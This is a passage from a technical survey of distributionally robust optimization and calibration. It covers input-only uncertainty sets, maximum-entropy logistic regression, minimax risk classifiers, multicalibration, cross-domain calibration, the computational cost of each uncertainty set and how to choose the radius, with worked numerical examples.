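The set excludes any real change in the label probabilities, whatever its radius. If only 80% of A cases are positive in a new population, the model still predicts 0.9. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) consider fixed label probabilities natural when human annotators produce the label by looking at the input. They are more doubtful of this assumption when reoffending is predicted from the type of crime, because unrecorded factors such as income and location also matter and vary between groups. Their extension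 assumes that such hidden factors change the expected loss at any input by at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0$ this is the input-only problem, and as $\delta$ grows it approaches ordinary DRO over both inputs and labels. The adversary can then change the label rates again, so the distortions of the CVaR and chi-squared sets return.

### Most data have one label per input

Duchi and colleagues guard against every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and is selected by its inputs alone. The worst-case loss has the dual

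$$\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta\bigr)_+\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This is CVaR applied to the expected loss at each input instead of the loss on each example. In the reference population, an A case has an expected loss of 0.325 under ERM, but the loss on any single A case is either 0.105 or 2.303. If every input in a dataset is unique, as patients and photographs usually are, we observe only one of those two losses for each input, not the expected loss. Using the observed loss instead gives ordinary CVaR, and the adversary again upweights the negatives in A.

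A simulation by Duchi and colleagues shows how ordinary CVaR can misdirect training. A line through the origin is fitted to two groups. The majority, 85% of cases, lies on the right and is noisy, while the minority lies on the left, has no noise, and has a slope of the opposite sign. ERM fits the majority and has a high error on the minority. Ordinary CVaR mostly gives weight to right-hand cases with large random errors, which no line could have predicted. An adversary that can reweight only by input gives weight to the minority instead, where a different line would reduce the error.

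Collecting several labels per input solves the problem in principle. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels per input, the error in estimating the worst-case loss shrinks like $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$ for bounded losses, which include log loss only if the predictions stay away from 0 and 1. Duchi and colleagues use a dataset of word pairs in which 13 people rated the similarity of each pair. Even with 13 labels, the average log loss on a single A input has a standard deviation of 0.18, about half the true difference in expected loss between A and B.

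Without repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input. They start from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta)_+\bigr]=\sup_{h:\,0\le h(x)\le1}\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x)\,(\ell-\eta)\bigr],$$

where $h$ is the weight that the adversary gives to an input. They then limit how fast $h$ can change. An unlucky case and its lucky neighbour must now get similar weights, so the adversary can no longer pick out the unlucky one. In the dual, the method moves some of each example's loss to nearby examples, at a cost that grows with distance, before comparing losses with the threshold.

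The smoothness constant $L$ controls how strongly the method protects the conditional label probabilities from reweighting. At $L=0$ all weights are equal and the method reduces to ERM, and as $L$ grows without limit it becomes ordinary DRO. Setting $L$ too high therefore brings back the miscalibration that the input-only set was meant to prevent, while setting it too low gives no robustness.

The price is a slow guaranteed rate of learning in high dimension. With $d$ input features and a tuning parameter $p$ between 1 and 2, the error bound shrinks like

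$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}.$$

Even at $p=2$, halving the bound takes 4 times as much data with one feature, about 2,000 times as much with ten, and about $2\times10^{15}$ times as much with fifty. Values of $p$ nearer 1 approximate the intended worst case better, but the bound then shrinks even more slowly as data is added.

Duchi and colleagues think this rate is too pessimistic. They prove that their estimate becomes a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss at the faster rate $n^{-1/4}$, whatever the dimension. In simulations with up to 10 features, the method did substantially better than ERM and ordinary DRO with as few as 500 cases. With 50 features, it overtook both at sample sizes above 1,000. It also beat ordinary DRO when the smoothness constant varied over several orders of magnitude. However, Duchi and colleagues chose that constant using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 repeated labels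 each, which someone who needs this method would not have. The simulations also used regression with absolute error, so they don't show how the method affects predicted probabilities.

### Fixed averages lead to logistic regression

Suppose instead that the distribution of inputs is fixed and the adversary may change the label probabilities, as long as the average of $y\,\phi_j(x)$ stays the same for each of the chosen input features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$. For example, if $\phi_j$ is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, this fixes the share of all cases that are both in A and positive.

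Under log loss the robust model reports the label probabilities with the greatest entropy. Writing $e(q)$ for the Shannon entropy of a label with positive rate $q$, the adversary solves

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e(q(x))\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[q(x)\phi_j(x)]=\mathbb{E}_P[y\,\phi_j(x)]\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Give each constraint a multiplier $w_j$. The slope of $e$ is $-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so setting the total slope to zero at each input gives

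$$\log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x).$$

This is logistic regression. The log-odds are linear in the features because of the choice of averages, not by assumption. Farnia and Tse credit the log-loss case to Berger and colleagues (1996) and show that squared error leads to linear regression in the same way.

Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood sets the slope of the log loss to zero in each $w_j$, which means

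$$\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(y-f(x))\,\phi_j(x)\bigr]=0.$$

The prediction errors average to zero when multiplied by any feature. With a constant feature, this means the mean prediction equals the base rate, which is the intercept condition from robust logistic regression. With a feature that indicates membership in a group, the mean prediction in that group equals the group's base rate.

| Averages fixed on the reference population | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | ECE |
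|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positives in A, share of positives overall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Share of positives overall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share of positives in A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In the last row nothing restrains the adversary on B, so B's labels become a coin flip.

Zero average error along each feature is weaker than calibration. Suppose three equally common inputs, $x=-1$, 0 and 1, have positive rates of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and we fix the averages for the features 1 and $x$.

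| Input | Positive rate | Prediction | Rate minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

Apart from rounding, the errors sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by $x$, but the ECE is 0.11. The model is calibrated on the maximum-entropy distribution, which has the predicted rates and the same averages as the data. Adding the feature $x^2$ would fix all three rates.

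### Tolerances on the averages

Sample averages are uncertain, so it makes sense to let each one vary by up to $\varepsilon_j$. Farnia and Tse prove that this adds a penalty to logistic regression. With a separate tolerance for each feature, the penalty is $\sum_j\varepsilon_j|w_j|$. The average error along feature $j$ is then at most $\varepsilon_j$, and it reaches that limit whenever the feature's weight $w_j$ is not zero.

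The choice of features determines where the error falls. If the overall rate stays exact and the other feature is $+1$ on A and $-1$ on B, a tolerance of 0.05 gives predictions of 0.85 and 0.65, the same as a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 with fixed labels. If the features are instead separate indicators for A and B, each with a tolerance of 0.05, the predictions are 0.80 and 0.50. The ECE doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and the prediction for B no longer favours the positive label.

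Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, derive tolerances from confidence intervals, so that features with poorly estimated averages get a heavier penalty. To cover $m$ averages of quantities between 0 and 1 with confidence $1-\delta$, they use

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log m+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the two group indicators, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.047, and the robust predictions are about 0.81 and 0.51. This correction is large compared with the sampling errors of the two observed rates, which are about 0.01 and 0.02. Mazuelas and colleagues note that people commonly choose such penalties by cross-validation, which would probably give a much smaller value here.

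#### Kernel balls

A maximum mean discrepancy ball limits the changes in a whole space $\mathcal H$ of averages at once. By the definition of the distance, if the loss itself belongs to $\mathcal H$, no distribution within radius $r$ can have an expected loss above

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+r\,\|\ell\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

Accordingly, Staib and Jegelka's *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (2019) finds that this kind of DRO is roughly equivalent to penalising the Hilbert norm. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) notes that Staib and Jegelka's dual requires the loss to lie in $\mathcal H$, while the duality theorem in Zhu and Diehl's *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) does not. In that theorem, the loss can be replaced by a function in $\mathcal H$ that lies above it everywhere.

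These balls include changes to the labels, so they disturb calibration. With a kernel that is 1 for identical examples and 0 otherwise, a radius of 0.071 gives predictions of about 0.80 and 0.58. With a smoother kernel, a smaller ball is enough to give similar inputs the same rate. To give both A and B a rate of 0.75, the adversary can move 7.5% of the population from positive to negative in A, and as many from negative to positive in B. If the kernel gives A and B cases a similarity of $c$ when their labels match and zero when they differ, the distance between the original and changed populations is $0.15\sqrt{1-c}$. The ball therefore needs a radius of 0.15 to include the changed population at $c=0$, but only 0.015 at $c=0.99$. Applying the kernel ball to the inputs alone, with the label probabilities fixed, would avoid this problem.

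#### Minimax risk classifiers

Mazuelas and colleagues object to fixing the distribution of inputs at the one observed in the sample. The true distribution of inputs will almost never match a finite sample exactly, so the set excludes the true distribution, and its worst-case loss guarantees nothing about new data. Their minimax risk classifiers fix only the averages of features of the input and label together, within tolerances. The set then includes the true distribution with high probability, and when it does, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss. *MRCpy* (2021) presents a software library that implements both versions, and notes that the one with fixed inputs matches popular techniques but provides no such bound.

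Letting the input distribution vary can reduce refinement. Suppose we fix only the shares of positives in A and in B, at 45% and 30% of the population. The adversary can then divide the negatives between the groups freely. It puts 15% in A and 10% in B, instead of 5% and 20%, which makes the positive rate 0.75 in both. The robust model therefore predicts 0.75 for everyone, whereas with fixed inputs the same two averages gave 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. The usual feature mappings avoid this by also recording the negatives in each group.

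The choice of loss matters more. Most work on these classifiers, including *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025), minimises the worst-case probability of error. Such a classifier may choose labels at random, and it outputs the probability of picking each label. When the rates of A and B are known exactly, it always picks "positive" for both. Reading that output as the probability of the outcome would be a serious mistake. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) says that log loss can be better suited to estimating probabilities.

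### Multicalibration

Logistic regression makes the errors average to zero along each feature, over all cases together. Multicalibration asks for the same thing separately among the cases that share a prediction. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, define it, for a family $\mathcal G$ of functions of the input, as

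$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))\,g(x)\mid f(x)\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

If each $g$ is the indicator of a group, the model is calibrated on each of these groups, which may overlap. A general $g\ge0$ reweights the inputs.

That makes the link to input-only sets direct. Let a new population have the same label probabilities and let $w(x)$ be its density ratio, the factor by which each input becomes more common. Among cases with prediction $v$, the average error in the new population is

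$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(x)(y-v)\mid f(x)=v\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(x)\mid f(x)=v\bigr]},$$

which is zero if $w$ belongs to $\mathcal G$. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to Kim and colleagues. A multicalibrated model therefore stays calibrated on every shifted population whose density ratio is in the family, whereas a robust model with restricted outputs may be calibrated only on the worst one. The model that predicts 0.75 for everyone shows why ordinary calibration is not enough. If the share of A rises from 50% to 80%, 84% of cases are positive and the model's predictions are too low. The indicator for A would have exposed the problem beforehand.

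If we only need the average outcome in the new population, weaker conditions are enough. *HappyMap* (2023) recounts that even multiaccuracy, which does not condition on the prediction, gives estimates competitive with the best reweighting in the family. In the three-input example, suppose the shares of $-1$, 0 and 1 become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The density ratio is then linear in $x$, and the mean prediction equals the new positive rate of 0.70. If the shares instead become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the ratio is not linear, and the mean prediction is 0.61 while the positive rate is 0.65.

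In practice nobody knows the density ratio, so the guarantee depends on how well the family approximates it. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives an error bound that depends on that approximation. It also cites two studies, from 2022 and 2025, in which multicalibrated predictors matched and often outperformed standard reweighting methods under input shift, both overall and within subgroups.

Wu and colleagues go further and prove that, with a rich enough family, a multicalibrated model has nearly the lowest possible squared error on every input-shifted population. The constants make this guarantee impractical. For a model with ten distinct predictions, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.03 of the best requires a multicalibration error below $4\times10^{-17}$ on the training distribution, which no dataset could verify.

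### Calibration across domains

Multicalibration with functions of the input still assumes that label probabilities given the input are fixed. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption and require a model to be calibrated separately in each of several training domains, such as hospitals. If the outcome occurs in 85% of cases with a prediction of 0.9 at one hospital and 95% at another, they suspect that the model relies on something whose relation to the outcome changes between hospitals.

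A model that is calibrated on each training domain is also calibrated on every mixture of them, because among the cases with prediction $v$ the positive rate is $v$ in each domain. Group DRO protects against exactly this set of mixtures, but its robust model is calibrated on the worst mixture and usually on few others. Calibration on every domain can be impossible, however, as in the two-group example with rates of 0.2 and 0.6.

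A model may have to give up refinement to be calibrated in every domain, where this is possible. Suppose the shape in an image agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. If the two domains are equally large, a model that uses only colour and reports 85% confidence is calibrated on the pooled data but off by five percentage points in each domain. A model that uses only shape and reports 75% confidence is calibrated in both. It is less accurate on the training data, but it remains calibrated in a new domain where colour agrees only 10% of the time.

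Wald and colleagues prove that a linear classifier calibrated across domains must ignore all such unstable features, if the features are Gaussian given the label and the domains are varied enough. The theorem requires more than twice as many domains as unstable features, so ten unstable features would require at least 21 hospitals. It also assumes unlimited data from each domain, and they present it more as motivation for the method than as justification.

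Wu and colleagues later showed that one pooled dataset is enough if the functions in the multicalibration condition can depend on both the input and the label, and include the density ratio of each domain to the pool. They also proved a version for approximate calibration. When the functions depend on the label, even the true conditional probabilities for the pooled data may not satisfy the condition. If the label itself is one of the functions, only a model that predicts every label perfectly could satisfy it.

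For neural networks, Wald and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the outputs with an increasing function. One fits the function to the pooled validation data, and the other minimises the highest squared error across the domains, which is itself a small group DRO problem. Their third method, CLOvE, fine-tunes the network's top layers with a penalty on the calibration error in each domain. When the domains share a base rate, a model that predicts that rate for every input is calibrated in all of them, so they combine the penalty with an ordinary loss. The results below are for networks first trained with ERM.

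| Accuracy on unseen domains | ERM | Pooled relabelling | Worst-domain relabelling | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Land use in satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |

On a dataset of toxic online comments, the same fine-tuning raised the group accuracy of a network trained with group DRO from 71.7% to 80.1%.

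These gains are in accuracy, and the main results do not include calibration on the unseen domains. The tumour result comes from only four runs per method, and the accuracy of the ERM networks had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across those runs. Half of the tumour improvement came from relabelling alone. In a yes-or-no task, an increasing relabelling can change accuracy only by moving the threshold between the two answers, so that half gives no evidence on whether the network ignores unstable features. The land-use result is more convincing, because CLOvE gained 11.5 points over ERM and the runs varied by less than 2 points.

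Calibration in the training domains also looks useful for choosing between models. Across the networks that Wald and colleagues trained on coloured digits, average ECE in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the new domain, compared with −0.59 for the penalty used in invariant risk minimization, an earlier method with the same aim. The digits are a favourable test because the relationship between colour and label is reversed in the new domain, so a model that relies on colour is bound to do badly there.

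## What each uncertainty set costs to optimise

The robust predictions discussed so far are exact solutions. In practice, an algorithm approximates them from small batches of data, and the approximation affects the predicted probabilities as well as the running time. Approximations that take little compute often underestimate the worst-case loss, so the model trains against a weaker adversary than intended.

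### From one weight per example to one or two numbers

With a million training examples, the worst-case distribution in an f-divergence ball is defined by a million weights, and their optimal values change whenever the model does. The dual replaces these weights with at most two numbers, a multiplier $\lambda$ on the divergence constraint and a loss threshold $\eta$. Only $\lambda$ remains for a KL ball, because the optimal threshold has a formula, while only $\eta$ remains for CVaR and chi-squared balls.

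When the adversary pays a penalty on divergence instead of facing a limit, one number is enough for any f-divergence. Written for losses, the form that Gotoh and colleagues use is

$$\min_{f,\,c}\ \Bigl\{c+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\phi^*\bigl(\delta(\ell-c)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr\},\qquad \phi^*(s)=\sup_{z}\{zs-\phi(z)\},$$

where $1/\delta$ is the penalty. For KL, $\phi^*(s)=e^s-1$, and the best $c$ is the tilted loss with $t=\delta$.

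This objective is an average over examples, so stochastic gradient descent can optimise $c$ along with the model's parameters. The gradient from one random example is correct on average, though it may be very noisy. The CVaR dual works the same way and multiplies each gradient by at most $1/\alpha$, whereas KL weights have no upper limit.

### Small batches weaken the adversary

A simpler method drops the extra parameter and solves the adversary's problem separately for each batch. For a KL penalty, this means taking the logarithm of the batch average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. For CVaR, it means averaging the highest $\alpha$ share of the losses in the batch. Each takes a line or two of code in standard deep-learning software.

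Estimating the worst-case loss separately on each batch gives a value that is too low on average. The dual is a minimum over $c$ or $\eta$, and this method uses the best value for each batch instead of one value for all the data. The average of these separate minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average. With one example per batch, the logarithm in the KL dual cancels the exponential, and the method reduces to ERM.

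The effect on the probabilities can be large. For example, training on A cases alone with a KL penalty at $\lambda=1$ should give a prediction of 0.75.

| Batch size | Prediction on A | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| All the data | 0.75 | 2.00 |

Small batches happen to bring the model closer to calibration here, but they also make any correction based on the theoretical temperature inaccurate. At $\lambda=1$ the correction doubles the log-odds. After training with batches of two, this changes a predicted probability of 0.84 to 0.96.

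For CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate from a batch of ten uses only the highest loss. For the ERM model on the reference population, that estimate averages 1.45, while the true CVaR is 1.61. With batches of 100, the gap is about 0.002. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues bound the bias for bounded losses by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the batch size. The bound therefore shrinks as $\alpha n$, the number of tail examples in a batch, grows.

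Batch estimates of the KL objective are especially unreliable when outcomes are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are positive and the model correctly predicts a probability of 0.01 for every case. At $\lambda=1$, $e^{\ell}$ is 100 for each positive case, so positives account for half of its average. A random batch of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no positives, in which case the estimated worst-case loss is 0.01 instead of the full-data value of 0.69.

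### Gradient counts that do not grow with the dataset

Levy and colleagues study convex losses, which include log loss for logistic regression. They count how many gradients of single examples an algorithm needs to come within $\tau$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the counts are:

| Set | Gradient evaluations | With α = 0.1, ρ = 1, λ = 1 and τ = 0.01 |
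|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | $1/(\alpha\tau^2)$ | 100,000 |
| Chi-squared ball of radius ρ | $\rho/\tau^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Chi-squared penalty λ | $1/(\lambda\tau^2)$ | 10,000 |

None of these guarantees depends on the number of examples or parameters. With a million examples, a method that uses the full dataset at each step needs a million gradients per step. Earlier guarantees for CVaR grew like $1/\alpha^2$, and no earlier guarantees of this kind existed for chi-squared balls.

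The two chi-squared counts are consistent. Adding a penalty with coefficient $\lambda=\tau/\rho$ inside a ball of radius $\rho$ changes the worst-case loss by at most $\tau$, and substituting this $\lambda$ into the penalty count, $1/(\lambda\tau^2)$, gives the ball count, $\rho/\tau^3$.

Levy and colleagues use a multilevel estimator to remove most of the batch bias with little computation. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of random size, with each doubling half as likely as the last. It computes the gradient on the whole batch, subtracts the average of the gradients on the two halves, and divides by the probability of drawing that size. It then adds the gradient from a batch of the smallest size. The intermediate sizes cancel on average, so the expected result is the gradient for the largest batch allowed. If the largest batch has 1,024 examples and the smallest has one, a step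 uses only about ten examples on average. The estimator adds noise, which they bound for CVaR and the chi-squared penalty. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on those two problems in the worst case. In experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, their methods were 9 to 36 times more efficient than full-batch methods.

These counts do not cover plain KL balls. For the Cressie-Read family, the bias bound shrinks more slowly as batch size grows when $k$ is between 1 and 2, and KL is the limit at $k=1$. Levy and colleagues do analyse a KL penalty combined with CVaR's cap on the weights, where the cap prevents a single high-loss example from dominating a batch.

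Without convexity, the guarantees are much weaker. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a stochastic subgradient method to find a point where a smoothed version of its objective has a gradient of at most $\delta$. This point may not be the minimum. Finding it takes on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ steps, so halving $\delta$ takes 16 times as many. Each step also requires several global maximisations over the possible outcomes. Wasserstein balls usually require such maximisations too, but f-divergence balls don't.

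### Wasserstein balls require a search for every example

The Wasserstein dual also has a single scalar variable $\lambda$, but evaluating it requires a separate search for each training example over all the points to which the adversary could move that example. If that search has a closed-form solution, robust training can take almost as little computation as ERM. Logistic regression with fixed labels is the best case, because the adversary's entire effect reduces to a norm penalty on the weights.

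*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) gives an exact linear program for another case, where the outcome is a number in a fixed interval and the loss is the largest of several linear functions. An example is a shop that loses one amount per unsold item and another per missed sale. If the transport cost is an ordinary distance, each linear function minus that cost is piecewise linear in the destination, and it peaks at an end of the interval or at the starting point. The program therefore needs to check only those three points for each example and each function. With 1,000 examples and two linear functions, it has 6,000 constraints, which standard solvers handle easily.

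For other losses, Zhou and colleagues list general methods such as cutting planes. A cutting-plane method solves the problem for a finite list of destinations, searches for a worse destination outside the list, adds it and repeats.

For a neural network, the worst-case input is hard to find because the loss can have many peaks as a function of the input, and gradient ascent from the original image may stop at a low one. The estimated worst-case loss is then too low. Small batches also make the estimate too low, but a larger batch doesn't fix the error from gradient ascent.

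A strong enough penalty makes the search easy. If the transport cost is the squared distance and the second derivative of the loss along any direction is at most $M$, then the loss minus $\lambda$ times the cost is concave once $\lambda\ge M/2$, and gradient ascent will find its maximum. In the one-feature logistic example, $M$ is $w^2/4$, so for the ERM weight of 2.2 any $\lambda$ above about 0.6 is enough. For a deep network $M$ may be very large, and with the common piecewise-linear activations no such $M$ exists. The user also can't set the radius directly, and can guard only against adversaries weak enough that $\lambda\ge M/2$.

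Sinkhorn sets avoid the search by averaging over random destinations, but this average is inside a logarithm, so an estimate from a few draws is again too low. Suppose $\lambda\eta=0.25$, and the increase in loss minus the transport cost is 2 for 0.1% of destinations and 0 for the rest. Each of the rare destinations adds a term of $e^8$, about 3,000, to the sum being averaged, so together they make up three-quarters of the average. A sample of 100 destinations misses all of them 90% of the time. Reducing $\eta$ makes this problem worse, while raising it blurs the data more.

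*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers drawing destinations with the Langevin algorithm instead, and cites a convergence result for it. The algorithm starts from some point and repeatedly takes a small step towards higher values, adding random noise each time, so more of its draws land where the factor is large. The paper also cites skwdro, a 2024 software library by Vincent, Azizian and colleagues for Wasserstein robust machine learning. The equivalent library for sets with fixed averages is MRCpy.

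### Contamination and smoothed divergences

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use a set with an even simpler adversary. The adversary mixes a share $\beta$ of arbitrary cases into the data, so the worst-case loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\beta\,\sup_z \ell(z).$$

If A and B are the only possible inputs and $\beta=0.05$, the adversary adds negatives to A. The robust model predicts 0.81 on A and still predicts 0.60 on B. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 also lets the adversary remove the best-predicted 5%, which replaces the mean in the formula with CVaR at level $1-\beta$ and lowers the prediction on A to 0.80.

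The difficulty is the supremum. In a logistic regression with unbounded inputs, some possible case has an arbitrarily high loss unless all the weights are zero. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the contamination to a region that holds most of the data, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and bound the loss outside it separately. They choose the size of the region by sorting $m$ held-out cases by their distance from the centre, and they allow for sampling error with a margin of

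$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\delta$ here is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 held-out cases and 95% confidence the margin is 0.043, so a region must contain 99.3% of them to guarantee that it covers 95% of the population. With 200 cases the margin is 0.096, and no region can give that guarantee. For common losses the robust problem becomes a linear or second-order cone program. Chen and colleagues report shorter solve times than classical DRO methods on inventory, house-price and text-classification tasks.

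Liu and colleagues combine reweighting the data with moving it. They smooth the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, or with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows small moves everywhere and large moves for a small share of the mass. They smooth it because the statistical guarantee for the likelihood set can fail when outcomes are continuous. They claim that smoothed f-divergence problems are no harder to solve than problems with f-divergence or Wasserstein sets. This is encouraging for logistic regression, but for a neural network the smoothed problem is probably about as hard as the Wasserstein one, because the adversary can still move inputs and training still has to search for the worst moves.

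### Choosing the radius

The radius can shrink as data accumulate if sampling error is the only concern, but it has to stay fixed if the population is expected to change, because more data from the old population don't make that change any smaller.

Kuhn and colleagues observe that if the radius shrinks to zero and the empirical distribution converges to the true one, DRO eventually becomes the ordinary problem under the true distribution. With a proper loss and an unrestricted model, the robust predictions then converge to the true probabilities.

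Under the square-root approximation for small KL balls, setting $\rho=1.92/N$ for $N$ cases makes the worst-case loss approximately equal to the mean loss plus 1.96 standard errors, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The table shows the distortion on the reference population if the observed rates equal the true ones, alongside the average error that sampling alone causes in ERM's predictions.

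| Cases | ECE, radius 1.92/N | ECE, radius 0.05 | Average sampling error of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.004 |

With the shrinking radius, the distortion falls as $1/\sqrt N$ and stays slightly larger than the sampling error it guards against. With a fixed radius of 0.05, the distortion does not shrink, even with unlimited data. The predictions are then right if the worst-case shift occurs but remain wrong if the population stays the same.

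Some guarantees also require a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows. The likelihood set underestimates the true loss with a probability of about $e^{-\rho N}$. If a 5% chance is acceptable, $\rho$ can be about $3/N$, and the distortion vanishes as $N$ grows. But making that chance fall exponentially with $N$ requires a constant $\rho$, so the distortion remains even if the population never changes.

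Some users want a ball that contains the true distribution with high confidence. For continuous data, Liu and colleagues point out that no f-divergence ball around the sample can contain it unless the ball contains every distribution. A Wasserstein ball can, but with $d>2$ dimensions its radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. In the one-feature logistic example, the ECE equalled the radius, so a radius that shrinks this slowly would leave the predictor miscalibrated even with a large sample.

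Most users need only a valid bound on the fitted model's loss, which doesn't require the uncertainty set to contain the true distribution. In a ten-feature simulation by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, the radius that gave such a bound shrank much faster as the sample grew than the rate for containing the true distribution. At that rate, 100 times as much data would have reduced the radius by little more than a third.

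#### Trading average loss against variance

Gotoh and colleagues criticise preset confidence levels of 90%, 95% or 99% because they don't depend on the data or the loss. In their portfolio example, with ten assets and 50 months of returns, such levels gave very conservative solutions. Choosing $\delta$ by average performance on resampled data instead gave $\delta=0$, which provides no robustness.

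They suggest plotting the mean of resampled performance against its variance for a range of $\delta$ and choosing a point on that curve. In the portfolio example, $\delta=3$ cut the variance by 42% and lowered expected utility by only 0.07%. They also describe an earlier approach in which the user sets a performance target and takes the largest $\delta$ whose worst-case performance meets that target.

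This trade-off needs more caution for predicted probabilities, because a KL penalty lowers the variance by tempering them. In an unrestricted model, $\delta=0.4$, which looks attractive on the curve for the breast cancer data, would turn a true rate of 0.90 into a prediction of 0.83. Anyone who will use the predictions as probabilities should add a calibration measure to the plot.

#### Learning the shape and size from held-out data

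A fixed radius sometimes compensates for a model's systematic error. Zhou and colleagues propose correcting the model first, so that the radius only has to cover the remaining uncertainty. They work with models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome.

For each held-out case, Zhou and colleagues compute the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every kind of input. If they aren't, they train a second model to learn how the distribution of these values depends on the input. This gives a rule for moving outcomes, which they apply to every distribution in the Wasserstein ball, moving the ball's centre and changing its shape.

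Suppose a model predicts that demand is uniform between 0 and 100, but the actual share of days with demand below $100u$ is $u^2$. Demand then falls below the predicted median of 50 on only a quarter of days, and the true median is 71. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 16.7, so a ball around the original prediction needs at least that radius to contain the true distribution, however much data there is. After the prediction is corrected, the radius only has to cover the error in estimating the correction and the error from approximating the distribution with a finite sample, both of which vanish with enough data.

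Zhou and colleagues report better decisions than with ordinary Wasserstein DRO in simulations and in a study of power outages, including comparisons with models retrained on the extra data. Their theory requires a continuous outcome in a bounded interval, so it doesn't directly cover yes-or-no labels. It also assumes that the held-out cases come from the population where the decisions will apply. A later shift would still need its own margin.

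Chen and colleagues choose their contamination share by validation when no cases from the new population are available. That share represents a possible shift, so the prediction of 0.81 on A would not return to 0.90 as the training set grows.

### Computation and scaling compared

In the table below, $\tau$ is the permitted gap from the lowest worst-case loss, and the gradient counts apply to convex losses.

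| Set | What training has to compute | How the cost scales |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or ball | The log of an average, plus a search over λ for a ball | About the cost of ERM per step, but rare high losses require large batches |
| CVaR | One threshold | $1/(\alpha\tau^2)$ gradients, whatever the size of the dataset |
| Chi-squared ball | One threshold | $\rho/\tau^3$ gradients, whatever the size of the dataset |
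| Chi-squared penalty | One threshold | $1/(\lambda\tau^2)$ gradients, whatever the size of the dataset |
| Wasserstein, logistic regression with fixed labels | A norm penalty | About the cost of ERM |
| Wasserstein, piecewise-linear loss and numerical outcome | A linear program | Constraints grow with the number of examples times the number of linear pieces |
| Wasserstein, neural network | The worst move for every example | Extra gradient steps for every example, with no guarantee of finding the worst move |
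| Sinkhorn | An average over sampled moves | More samples per example as the smoothing shrinks |
| Smoothed f-divergence | Weights and moves together | No harder than f-divergence or Wasserstein sets, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Contamination | The mean loss plus the highest loss in a region | A linear or second-order cone program for common losses |
| Mixtures of known groups | One weight per group | About the cost of ERM, if every group has enough cases |
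| Fixed averages, log loss and fixed inputs | Penalised logistic regression | About the cost of ERM |
| Input-only shifts | The expected loss at each input | Limited mainly by the data needed to estimate that loss |

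## Measured calibration of robustly trained networks, and recalibration

When the adversary can change labels, the ideal robust model is usually less confident than the observed frequencies justify. Trained neural networks are usually overconfident on new data because they overfit. The two errors can cancel, so a robustly trained network may have a lower ECE than an ordinary one even though robust training does not preserve calibration.

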